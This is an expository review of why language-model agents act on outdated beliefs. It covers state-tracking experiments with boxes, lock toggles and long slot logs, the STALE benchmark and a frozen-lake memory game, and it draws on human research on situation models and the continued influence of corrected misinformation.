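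This shortcut works in the usual version of the task, where no object is in two boxes at once. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. In the first, the text says that a hat is removed from Box 0, although the hat is in Box 3. CodeLlama left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of texts and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. This test is rather unfair, because a person might also wonder whether the hat had gone. A fairer test puts a pill in each of two boxes and then removes one pill. CodeLlama left out the remaining pill in 56 per cent of these texts and Llama-3.1-70B in 27 per cent. When the text said that a peach was removed from one box and then put in another, CodeLlama left it out in 62 per cent of texts and Llama-3.1-70B in only 1 per cent.

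Erasing the tag restored the missing hat or pill in 59 to 74 per cent of failures. It restored CodeLlama's missing peach in only 24 per cent, probably because the model also has to work out which instruction came later. An agent that relied on this shortcut could read that someone has taken the projector out of room 4 and then omit the projector that is still in room 7. This error would show how a model can go wrong when it combines changes without working through them in order, though it wouldn't be a stale belief, because the projector in room 7 never moved.

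### A task in which every action depends on the current state

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested models as agents in a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent gives one command per turn, for up to eight turns. It has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. The opening message gives the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles one lock at random, and an announcement names the file but not its new state. The agent can use a turn to check a file, or it can work out the state from its context.

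To work it out, let *L* be 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked. If *L*₀ is the last stated value and *n* is the number of toggles since then, the current value is

L = (L₀ + n) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by two. Here is a short episode that follows these rules:

| Moment | What the agent reads or writes | State of beta.log |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | beta.log is locked | locked |
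| After command 2 | A job toggled beta.log | unlocked |
| Command 3 | The agent notes that beta.log is unlocked, but archives gamma.log first | unlocked |
| After command 4 | A job toggled beta.log | locked |
| Command 5 | The agent decides whether to archive beta.log | locked |

The agent's note was correct at command 3, when *L* was (1 + 1) mod 2 = 0. By command 5, *L* is (1 + 2) mod 2 = 1 and the note is wrong. If the agent archives beta.log because of the note, it acts on a stale belief. No sentence after the second toggle states that the file is locked, so the agent can't learn the current state by finding the latest statement of it.

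Mouseli and Moayedi ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B, which can either reason before each command or answer directly. Without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3 per cent, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the context. Removing all earlier reasoning made almost no difference as long as the model still reasoned at each turn. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2 per cent without reasoning to between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent with it.

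Better updating probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B violated the rule on log files 112 times, and in 106 of those cases the last stated value was "locked" and nothing had toggled the file since. The agent had the correct state in its context and broke the rule anyway. It never did so before the first toggle, so the announcements may have disrupted its use of facts that hadn't changed, but Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test this.

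### When a correct note goes out of date

Another of their experiments tested updating more directly, using 75 saved situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked. In one version of each situation, nothing else happened to the file, and in the other, a new announcement said that a job had toggled it. The table shows how many times out of 75 Qwen3-8B then tried to move or delete the file.

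| What the agent had | File still unlocked | File now locked |
|---|---|---|
| No notes, no reasoning | 10 | 10 |
| Notes, no reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| No notes, reasoning | 36 | 19 |
| Notes, reasoning | 52 | 21 |

When the agent didn't reason, keeping the notes raised the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The notes made it much more likely to move the file, and the announcement that they were out of date had little effect. When the agent reasoned before acting, the announcement reduced its moves from 52 to 21. Notes helped while they were still correct, cutting unsafe moves from 19 to 3 in 75 other situations where the agent had noted that a file was locked.

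Qwen3.5-9B didn't show the same harm from outdated notes. When it didn't reason, it moved the newly locked file 20 times without notes and 17 times with them. When it reasoned and had notes, it moved the file once and checked it first in 36 of the 75 situations.

In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the same file had changed at least once before the new announcement, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 cases it wrote that the file had been toggled "again". Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the two events, so they labelled each announcement with its position, such as "Event after command 4", and explained that each line was a separate event. When they reran both versions, these changes halved the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels didn't clearly help the agent when it didn't reason. These results suggest that updating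 and interference can combine, because the model has to count the toggles and miscounts when two of them look alike.

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether each file was locked. They measured how often a model gave a locked file a higher score for "locked" than an unlocked file, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 99 per cent when the last stated value still held but 28 per cent after an odd number of toggles, so its answers tended to follow the outdated value. Its own reasoning raised the score after toggles to 77 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B scored 56 per cent with or without reasoning.

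After an odd number of toggles, probes of Qwen3-8B's internal activity averaged only 54 to 61 per cent on the same scale. After plain overwrites, Guo and colleagues could usually read the current value even when attention had drifted to an old one, but the text states the current value after an overwrite and doesn't after a toggle. We would expect low probe scores if the model hadn't worked out the current value, but they can't prove that it hadn't.

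### What the reasoning has to contain

Reasoning gives a model more tokens to process before it acts, and the extra processing might help regardless of the tokens' content. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by inserting different texts before the command in 400 saved situations per model. The table shows how many of all attempts to move or delete a file were on locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
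|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots made no clear difference, so extra tokens alone aren't enough. The results with the table of locks are a more serious problem for the updating explanation. The table gave the models the current state, which should have prevented the errors if the models failed only because they hadn't worked that state out. It lowered Qwen3-8B's share of unsafe attempts from 49 to 32 per cent, but the total number of violations rose because the model attempted more moves. The model's own reasoning evidently helped it apply the rule about locked files as well as work out the current state.

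When Qwen3-8B was given reasoning written for the opposite situation, it acted on that reasoning even though the text above it implied the opposite. Mouseli and Moayedi made 122 pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file started locked or unlocked. In each history, the background job then toggled the lock once. Without reasoning, the model moved the file in 17 pairs when it was now locked and in only 4 when it was now unlocked, the reverse of the correct pattern. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. With the reasoning written for the opposite history, those counts became 39 and 4.

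For Qwen3-8B, then, reasoning just before an action can serve as an updating step, but a mistake in that reasoning carries over into the action. Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning made it more cautious but no better at identifying files that were now safe to move. In 303 such pairs, moves of the locked file fell from 98 to 7, while moves of the unlocked file barely changed, from 13 to 12.

Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the whole history was always in the context. The task is also a limited test of the explanations, because a lock has only two states, so an agent that misses one toggle gives the same answer as one that recalls the old value.

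### Stronger models on long logs

Guo and colleagues tested much stronger models on a much longer version of the problem. Their logs describe a warehouse or a software release with 16 slots, each holding one numbered item. Every operation moves the contents of two, three or four slots around a cycle. For example, the item in slot 1 goes to slot 9, the item in slot 9 to slot 8, and the item in slot 8 to slot 1. Some operations don't count because they were cancelled or took place in a test environment. The model gets the starting contents and all 2,048 operations, and must name the item now in one slot.

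GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received the final contents of the slots instead of the log. Nine of Opus's responses reached the limit of 128,000 tokens without an answer, so it was right in 18 of the 31 cases where it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every response, so the token limit didn't cause its errors.

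All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is very weak evidence of interference, because nearly every item will have been in the slot at some point. In one failed log, the item in question changed slots about 210 times in the last 1,534 operations. At that rate, the item in a slot changes about 280 times over the whole log, and there are only 16 items.

In the same failure, Opus followed the slot backwards from the end of the log, took 210 steps correctly, and then went to the wrong slot at operation 514. Even rare errors at single steps can make a model fail often on long logs. If every log needs about 280 such steps and each has the same chance of error, a model that is right at about 99.8 per cent of steps will get only 58 per cent of the logs right.

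The number of steps isn't the only difficulty, though. On four trial logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer wrong from the full history and every answer right when Guo and colleagues removed the operations that didn't affect the answer. It was also right on all four when they left those operations in but marked them as cancelled. So it could follow the changes that determined the answer, but not when it also had to work out which operations those were. Four logs are too few for a firm conclusion, and a larger version of this test stopped early, although all 18 answers that came back were correct.

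In another set of 1,024-line logs, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each operation took effect on the line where it appeared. The difference could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if models are worse at applying changes described much earlier in the log.

### Why some changes need written steps

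There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble with long series of dependent changes. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the updating of a state as

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the state after change number *t*, *x*ₜ is that change, and *f* is the rule for applying it. A transformer, the kind of model discussed here, passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. It can compute the new state only after the old one, so the new state has to appear higher in the stack. If the model handles the changes one by one, it eventually runs out of layers. Writing the state down as text solves this, because the model reads that text from the bottom layer again.

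After some series of changes, a model can use a shortcut to find the current state. After plain overwrites, it can look for the last value, and after toggles, it can check whether their number is odd. The shell game, in which someone shuffles cups with a ball under one of them, is harder. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives it as an example of the hardest kind of state tracking, and the slots in Guo and colleagues' logs work the same way.

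Even in the shell game, a model can use fewer layers than there are changes. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, which a model can work out without knowing where the ball is. It can combine neighbouring changes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight changes take three rounds and 2,048 take eleven. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve all problems of this kind if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve them all for texts of every length, assuming a standard but unproved conjecture about the limits of parallel computation.

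This limit can't explain why a model with dozens of layers fails to count three toggles, and eleven rounds might also fit into a large model. As Mozer and colleagues point out, a proof that a solution exists doesn't show that training will find it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that training often doesn't. In its *StateBench* tests, transformers with 275 million parameters, trained specifically on series of up to 256 changes, failed to master swaps between variables even at lengths seen in training. Models with recurrent layers, which carry a state forward from one token to the next, mastered them at those lengths.

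Four much stronger models from September 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the same tests when each change simply gave a variable a new value. When a change depended on the variable's present value, as in "add 5 to x", or swapped two variables, their accuracy fell to chance once the text reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A model that scores near-perfectly on plain overwrites may therefore still fail to track changes that build on one another.

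In principle, written reasoning removes the limit on layers. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that the number of written steps only needs to grow in proportion to the length of the text. A model could write the new state after every change. Dots can't record the state, because they look the same whatever it is. But the guarantee assumes that the model gets each step right, and Opus made an error after 210 correct steps.

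### Is it enough to work out the state on demand?

Waiting to work out the state may be reasonable. If the full history is in the context and the agent has room to reason, it can reconstruct the state when it needs it, without tracking things that nobody asks about. An agent that keeps no notes also can't be misled by an old one. The logs offer some support for waiting. Opus described tracing one slot backwards in all 31 of its completed answers, whereas in six of the nine responses that ran out of room, it had started to simulate all 16 slots from the beginning. In short episodes, Mouseli and Moayedi's agents also did nearly as well when they worked everything out afresh as when they kept their earlier reasoning.

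This works less well as the history grows, because the agent has to repeat the work every time. An agent that needed the state after each of 2,048 operations and always started from the beginning would process about 2.1 million operations in total. Each additional step also makes a mistake more likely. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the length of their episodes to sixteen turns, keeping all earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent, even though the model also reasoned at each turn.

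Combining the two approaches may therefore work better than using either alone. When Guo and colleagues inserted a correct summary of the slots before the last 512 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered all four trial questions correctly, after getting all four wrong without the summary. The agent still has to apply the changes made since the summary, and the summary has to be correct, which the software around the model could ensure. An agent that can run code could also replay the whole log with a short program, but Guo and colleagues gave the models no tools.

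Reconstruction also requires the old messages, which compaction can remove, and something that prompts the agent to start reconstructing. In the boxes task and the logs, a question names the box or slot. In the file system, the instructions forbid touching locked files, so an agent that reasons about its next command has a reason to consider the lock. An agent that has read about the swapped bookings and is now sending invitations from a finished draft has nothing similar to prompt it.

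## How readers revise their picture of a changing situation

People reading a story often work out the consequences of a change without being asked. Psychologists explain this with situation models, the mental pictures readers build of the people and things in a story, where they are, and when and why events happen. If language models have anything similar, an agent might remember a sentence about a change but fail to update its picture of the situation.

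### Remembering the situation and not the words

Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, describe an early experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath "them". Later, many thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake. Swapping the pronoun changes one word in either version, but the layout stays the same only when the turtles are on the log, so people had evidently remembered the layout.

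Readers build a situation model clause by clause. Suppose a story begins with Peter taking a lift to the fifth floor and continues, "He went to talk to his professor." The reader identifies "he" as Peter, gives Peter a goal, and assumes the place and time haven't changed because nothing signals a shift. Zwaan and Radvansky call this step updating, although it mostly just adds to the model. Readers have to revise the model when a new clause makes part of it false.

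In *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*, Zwaan, Langston and Graesser (1995) proposed the event-indexing model, in which readers connect events by time, place, people, causes and goals. They found support for it in the way people grouped verbs from simple stories. A new event is easier to add to the reader's picture of the situation if it shares more of these dimensions with the relevant part of that picture. For time, the relevant part is the latest event, but for goals it may be something a character set out to do many pages ago and hasn't yet achieved. Richter and Singer (2017) give an example in *Discourse updating*. After reading about the start of a marathon, people read a sentence about rain faster if the rain began half an hour later than if it began three days later.

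Readers follow some of the five dimensions more closely than others. Zwaan and Radvansky found plenty of evidence that readers routinely keep track of causes, but no strong evidence that they keep track of locations unless someone asks them to. A reader might therefore notice at once that the organiser of a meeting has resigned, but pay little attention to the room number.

Readers' inferences also depend on their task. In an experiment by Singer and Halldorson, people read that Terry was unhappy with either his dental health or his dental bill and phoned the dentist. Those who read about his health were then quicker to answer whether dentists require appointments, presumably because they had worked out why he phoned. The difference disappeared when people were proofreading, since they could process every word without asking themselves what was going on.

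### What stays in mind when the scene changes

*Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension* (Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, 1987) reports an experiment in which people read that John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. The story continued with John and didn't mention the sweatshirt again. Two sentences later, people were shown the word "sweatshirt" and had to say whether it had occurred in the story. They took longer if John had taken the sweatshirt off, although the word was equally far back in both versions. An object that stays with the character evidently remains easier to recall than one left behind.

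Richter and Singer report that Radvansky and Copeland (2001), in *Working memory and situation model updating*, found this effect mainly in readers who did best on a test of recognising which sentences fitted a situation they had read about.

Morrow, Bower and their colleagues found a similar effect with whole rooms. People memorised a map of a building and the objects in it, then read about a character walking through it. When asked whether two objects were in the same room, they answered fastest about the character's current room and more slowly about the one the character had just left. In one experiment, the character stood in the reception room thinking about how to rearrange the library, and people answered fastest about the library. So the information readers keep ready depends on what the story is currently about, which may not be the character's location.

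These results suggest that a good situation model would help with a room change, because room 4 should fade from attention once the meeting is in room 7. But situation models can interfere with each other. Radvansky and others had people memorise sentences such as "The potted palm is in the hotel" and "The potted palm is in the museum". People took longer to recognise a sentence when its object was also in other places, but other objects in the same place did not slow them down. A palm and a pay phone in one museum form a single situation, so they don't compete at recall as a palm in two places does. A meeting that moved from room 4 to room 7 is more like the palm in two places, so even a reader who understood the move might retrieve the wrong situation.

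### Facts that readers know are out of date

In 1998 O'Brien, Rizzella, Albrecht and Halleran tested whether an outdated fact still affects readers who know that it is outdated. Steiner (2011), in *Individual differences in updating information during reading*, reprints one of their stories, in which Mary meets a friend for lunch. In one version Mary loves junk food, and in another she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. Other versions say she is a vegetarian and then correct this, for instance by explaining that she used to be one or that her friend had made it up as a joke. In every version, after several sentences about other things, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries.

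People read that sentence most slowly when Mary was a vegetarian. They read it faster when the story had said she no longer was one, but still more slowly than when she had always loved junk food. If readers consulted only their current picture of Mary, her former diet shouldn't have mattered. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that each sentence automatically reactivates related information in memory, whether or not it still holds. Reading about the cheeseburger brings back what readers learned about Mary's eating habits, including what is no longer true.

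Another possible explanation for the delay is that the joke version only removes a reason not to expect a cheeseburger, while the junk-food version gives readers a strong reason to expect one by telling them that Mary eats at McDonald's three times a week. Guéraud, Harmon and Peracchi (2005) balanced the old and new information better. In one of their stories, three sentences about a builder's former fear of heights were followed by three about how much she now enjoyed working high above the city. Readers then had no trouble with the news that she wanted to go skydiving.

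A later experiment by O'Brien, Cook and Guéraud (2010) is harder to explain in this way. A woman persuades her husband not to cut down an old oak, but lightning strikes it and it has to come down. People still took longer to read that only a stump remained after this version than after one in which the couple simply decided to have the tree felled. Both versions state that the tree is gone, and a felled tree can't return. This case is also closer to a stale belief than the joke about Mary, because the tree really had been standing.

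The evidence is mixed. Zwaan and Madden found in 2004 that outdated information did not slow readers' responses to the current situation. O'Brien and colleagues replied that some of the critical words came at the end of a sentence, where readers pause anyway to put the sentence together, so a small delay would be hard to detect.

A reading delay doesn't show that readers still believe the outdated fact. They may briefly think of Mary as a vegetarian, remember that she isn't, and read on. These experiments therefore show that people can know a fact is outdated and still have it come to mind, but not that they would act on it.

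One sentence can remove the delay if it explains the change. Richter and Singer report that the cheeseburger didn't slow readers when Mary had given up vegetarianism on her doctor's advice. Rapp and Kendeou found something similar with a character called Albert, whose shoes lie under sweet wrappers and dirty laundry. Readers stopped expecting Albert to be messy when they learned that he had moved in the day before, but not when they learned only that he normally cared about his room. Steiner then found that such explanations helped only skilled readers, while the outdated information still slowed less skilled readers.

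### When a correction leaves a gap

Information can also affect the conclusions people draw even after it has been corrected. In a task devised by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet near a short circuit contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction saying the closet was empty. When they then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the paint and gas. This is called the continued influence effect.

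Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave this task to 61 students. Those who read the correction drew an average of 3.40 conclusions that fitted the paint and gas, compared with 3.88 for those who never read it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Forgetting can't explain why the correction had so little effect, because 80 per cent of those who read it recalled it. If only the other 20 per cent had been misled, the average would have been about 1.7.

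Just reading about paint and gas wasn't enough either. A third group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Four fifths of this group remembered the detail, but they drew only 1.13 such conclusions on average. The paint and gas influenced people when these materials helped to explain the fire.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert gave some of the students another explanation, which was that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table shows the average number of responses of each kind.

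| What people read | Conclusions fitting paint and gas | Conclusions fitting arson | Direct references to paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

A correction alone made almost no difference, while a correction with a replacement explanation removed most of the effect. People recalled the correction less often when it came with signs of arson (75 per cent) than when it came alone (95 per cent), so better memory for it doesn't explain the result. People seem to keep using a discredited cause because their account of the fire would otherwise lack one. But the replacement hardly reduced direct references to the paint and gas. Some of these references may only show that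 people remembered what the messages contained, because Johnson and Seifert also counted references in the recall test.

Johnson and Seifert found in 1994 that people relied on misinformation as much when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. Conclusions drawn before the correction therefore do not seem to explain why people keep relying on it. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that a detailed advance warning about the effect made people rely less on outdated information, but some influence remained.

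Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated one of the 1994 experiments with 44 French speakers and confirmed the result. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers according to how plausible each seemed, instead of writing their own. Laurent and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) as part of the evidence that corrections usually don't completely remove the influence of misinformation.

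Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) gave one group only the correction, which said that a closet reported to contain paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the original report did. A correction that repeats the false information can apparently introduce it. Labels that marked an old choice as outdated may have had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B in Guo and colleagues' tests.

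People in the warehouse task had to correct a mistake, because the closet had been empty all along, whereas someone who learns that a meeting has moved can still correctly believe that it used to be in room 4. This difference could make the move easier to accept, or make it easier to confuse the old room with the new one. The oak tree experiment suggests that true but outdated facts also come back to mind, but it measured only reading time.

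### Changing one detail or starting again

A reader can revise a situation model by changing one element and keeping the rest, or replace it with a new one. If a meeting moves from room 4 to room 7, changing the room may be enough. If the organiser cancels the meeting and plans a two-day workshop in another city, it makes more sense to build a new model.

According to the event-indexing model, readers adjust individual dimensions of their picture of a situation as they go. Event segmentation theory instead emphasises replacing the whole picture at event boundaries, where one event ends and another begins. Kurby and Zacks (2012), in *Starting from scratch and building brick by brick in comprehension*, tested both ideas by having people type their thoughts while reading a story. Richter and Singer report that readers responded to changes in single dimensions as well as to the start of new episodes,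 so people appear to update in both ways.

Changing only the room may leave the model with details that were true only of the old room, such as which floor it was on. Starting again avoids this, but the reader may lose details that are still correct. Kurby and Zacks also suggest that models' resistance to change is useful because it protects them from brief interruptions and distractions. A reader who rebuilt the whole model after each surprising sentence would soon lose track of the text.

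Walking through a doorway may make people forget objects in the room they left, but the evidence is mixed. In 2006, Radvansky and Copeland had people move through virtual rooms and tested their memory for objects. People remembered an object less well after leaving its room than after travelling the same distance within a larger room. One explanation is that walking through a door begins a new event, which makes the contents of the old one harder to recall. However, McFadyen and colleagues failed to replicate the effect in 2021, so doorways may not reliably cause forgetting. This failure weakens the idea that a change of scene automatically clears away old information, but it doesn't undermine the case for situation models, which has separate evidence from reading.

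### What the situation-model explanation predicts for agents

An agent that hasn't revised its picture of the situation may still repeat the sentence describing the change, and even draw the right conclusion when asked. Similarly, most of Johnson and Seifert's students remembered that the closet was empty but still used its supposed contents to explain the explosions.

People soon forget the exact wording of a text but remember the situation it describes for a long time. A language model, by contrast, keeps the wording in its context, but Tang and colleagues' experiments with boxes suggest that it may not work out the situation until a question requires it. An agent could therefore have a perfect record of what it read without having formed a current picture of the situation.

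If so, agents should handle stated changes better than implicit ones. When a meeting moves from room 4 to room 7, an agent that reads "the meeting is now in room 7" can copy the number. An email saying that the two rooms have swapped bookings helps only if the agent connects it with the meeting. The updating explanation also predicts this difference, but a single swap is easy to work out. If the agent answers correctly when asked how the email affects the meeting, yet sends people to room 4 when nobody asks, trouble working out the swap is probably not the cause.

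Another prediction is that facts that depend on a changed fact will also stay unrevised. Suppose the agent has a floor plan in its context that puts room 4 on the ground floor and room 7 on the second. After the move from room 4 to room 7, the agent might write "room 7" in the invitation but still tell a guest who uses a wheelchair that no lift is needed. Interference between the old and new room numbers can't easily explain this error, because the agent got the number right. The human evidence for this prediction is indirect. Correcting people immediately didn't help, although it should have if old conclusions were the main source of continued influence.

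The third prediction is that a belief will persist more when nothing replaces it. An agent that reads "the meeting is no longer in room 4" should be more likely to keep using room 4 than one that also learns the new room. A fair test must let the agent leave the room blank or ask the organiser, since an agent forced to give a number has seen only the old one. Interference could produce the same result, because a new room number would compete with the old one.

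A better test would vary the reason for the change. Two agents could read that a meeting is in room 4. One would then read that it has moved to room 7, and the other that it has moved to room 7 because a pipe burst in the old room. Both texts mention each room number equally often, so interference gives no obvious reason for a difference. If agents resemble the skilled readers in Steiner's experiments, reading about the burst pipe should make the second agent less likely to return to room 4.

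## Agents that miss what a change implies or trust their own expectations

An agent that hasn't updated its understanding of a situation may answer correctly when asked about a change, then act as if nothing had happened. Chao and colleagues tested for this with STALE, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies that an earlier fact is no longer true. The best model they tested answered 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly.

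### Changes that nobody mentions

For each scenario, a language model wrote a remark that established a fact about a user, such as where they lived or how often they saw friends. Another model then wrote a later remark that implied the fact was no longer true but didn't mention that fact. Researchers reviewed every scenario and threw out those in which the second remark announced the change too openly or was too weak to overturn the first. Each remark went into its own short conversation with an assistant, and the two conversations were placed among 48 unrelated ones, making a history about as long as a novel.

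Half of the scenarios have two remarks about the same fact, like the move from Seattle to Portland, and half have two about linked facts, like the broken leg and the cycling. Models answered a direct question about the old fact, responded to a request that assumed it was still true, and carried out an ordinary task that depended on the new situation. In the cycling example, the task is to suggest the best way to get to a meeting at the office the next morning. The question, request and task were given in separate runs so that one answer couldn't help with another.

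The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. In each pair, the first number is for remarks about the same fact and the second for linked facts.

| Model | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
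| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |

All these models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores describe an earlier generation.

When both remarks concerned the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92 per cent of the direct questions and 71 per cent of the ordinary tasks. So in at least 21 per cent of these scenarios, it correctly answered the direct question about the change but failed to act on the change. Qwen3.5-27B did the same in at least 37 per cent. The situation-model explanation predicts this failure, which resembles the continued influence effect in people.

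Gemini's gap may be mostly an artefact of the scoring, though. A language model judged the answers, and when Chao and colleagues compared 240 of its verdicts with people's, 95.8 per cent matched. But on ordinary tasks, the model rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted. If it rejected acceptable answers at that rate on ordinary tasks throughout the test, Gemini's true scores on them would be about 85 and 66 per cent, not far below its scores on direct questions. Qwen's would rise only to about 47 and 28 per cent, which would still leave a gap. GPT-5.4 fits the prediction less well because, on linked facts, it did better at ordinary tasks than at direct questions.

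The models also did worse on linked facts than on changes to a single fact, as expected if they don't carry a change through to the facts that depend on it. But these scenarios also require more inference, so the updating explanation predicts the same result. The length of the history matters too. Patel found that GPT-5.4 answered 92 per cent of questions about changed facts correctly when it read only the relevant conversations. In STALE, models must find two remarks in a very long history and work out how they relate, and the scores don't separate these two difficulties.

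Attention measurements suggest that two Qwen models hardly connected the two remarks while reading. As the models processed the later conversation, they attended to the earlier one barely more than to the unrelated conversation beside it. When they reached the question, they attended more to both relevant conversations than to the unrelated ones beside them. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models seemed to work out the contents of boxes only once a question required it. On ordinary tasks, the models tended to attend more to the later conversation when they answered correctly. The comparison used at most 20 examples of each kind, and attention alone can't show what caused an answer.

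### A move from Seattle to Austin

In one scenario, a user mentions having lived in Seattle for a few years. Later the user talks about settling into a new place in Austin and setting up utilities, but never mentions leaving Seattle. Chao and colleagues traced how GPT-4o mini, using a memory store called LightMem, handled this scenario.

When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model answered that they had moved to Austin. But it began with advice about Seattle when asked for neighbourhood resources in a question that assumed the user lived there. LightMem had returned the Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth. The model also failed the ordinary task, but there none of LightMem's 20 notes were about Austin, so the model had no new information to act on.

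The second answer looks like a failure to use a revised picture of the user. It could equally come from competition at retrieval, because a question that mentions Seattle brings up notes about Seattle. Or the model may have gone along with the person asking. Someone who says "since the user rides a bike every day" and requests a maintenance plan may have more recent information than the history contains. The low scores on false premises are therefore weak evidence of stale beliefs, although they show that a user with outdated information can easily mislead a model.

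Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that decides, as each conversation arrives, which older notes still hold. With GPT-4o mini it scored 68.0 per cent overall, compared with 8.7 per cent for the model alone. It passed more than three quarters of the false-premise questions on average, but only 32 and 43 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Revising the notes evidently didn't ensure that the model acted on them.

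### Scenarios with more than one reading

The benchmark treats some implied changes as more certain than they are. In an example that Chao and colleagues use to explain linked facts, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland. Later, the user finds a bark scorpion in their boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday or working away for a month. A sensible assistant might keep both possibilities open or ask the user.

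On direct questions, the scoring allows for ambiguity in the remarks, and an answer passes if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold. On ordinary tasks, an answer fails if it is too vague, so a model that hedges could lose points for reasonable caution. This could account for some of the gap between recognising a change and acting on it. Members of the research team reviewed the scenarios, and the check on the judge used the same scoring rules, so neither shows how an outsider would read the remarks. Still, ambiguity can't excuse some failures, such as giving a cycling route to someone with a leg in a cast.

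### A safe square that has become a hole

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, removed this ambiguity with a simple game. An agent crosses a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid in which each square is either safe ice or a deadly hole. It has one note for each of the 64 squares, all correct when written. The experimenters then turn some ice into holes and some holes into ice. The agent sees the whole current grid at every step, so a note that marks a hole as safe contradicts what the agent can see. If the agent steps into the hole because of the note, it acts on a stale belief in the strict sense.

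When the current grid was a text list, four of the six models could usually identify the outdated notes. Their average F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a model flags every outdated note and no others, was above 0.88. These four models then played the game. The table shows the percentage of games in which the agent died after changes that affected clusters of squares, with about nine outdated notes per game.

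| Model | No notes | All notes | After removing notes the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 74.4 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 31.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

GPT-4o was good at finding the contradictions when that was its task, but it died more than twice as often with all the notes in its context as with none. When the experimenters removed the flagged notes, deaths fell almost to the level without notes. Most of the notes were still there, so the extra text wasn't the main problem. In one game, a note described a square as safe when it had become a hole, and the agent walked into it on its ninth step. With the flagged notes removed, including that one, the agent took a detour and reached the goal on step 26. Without any notes, it wandered until it ran out of moves.

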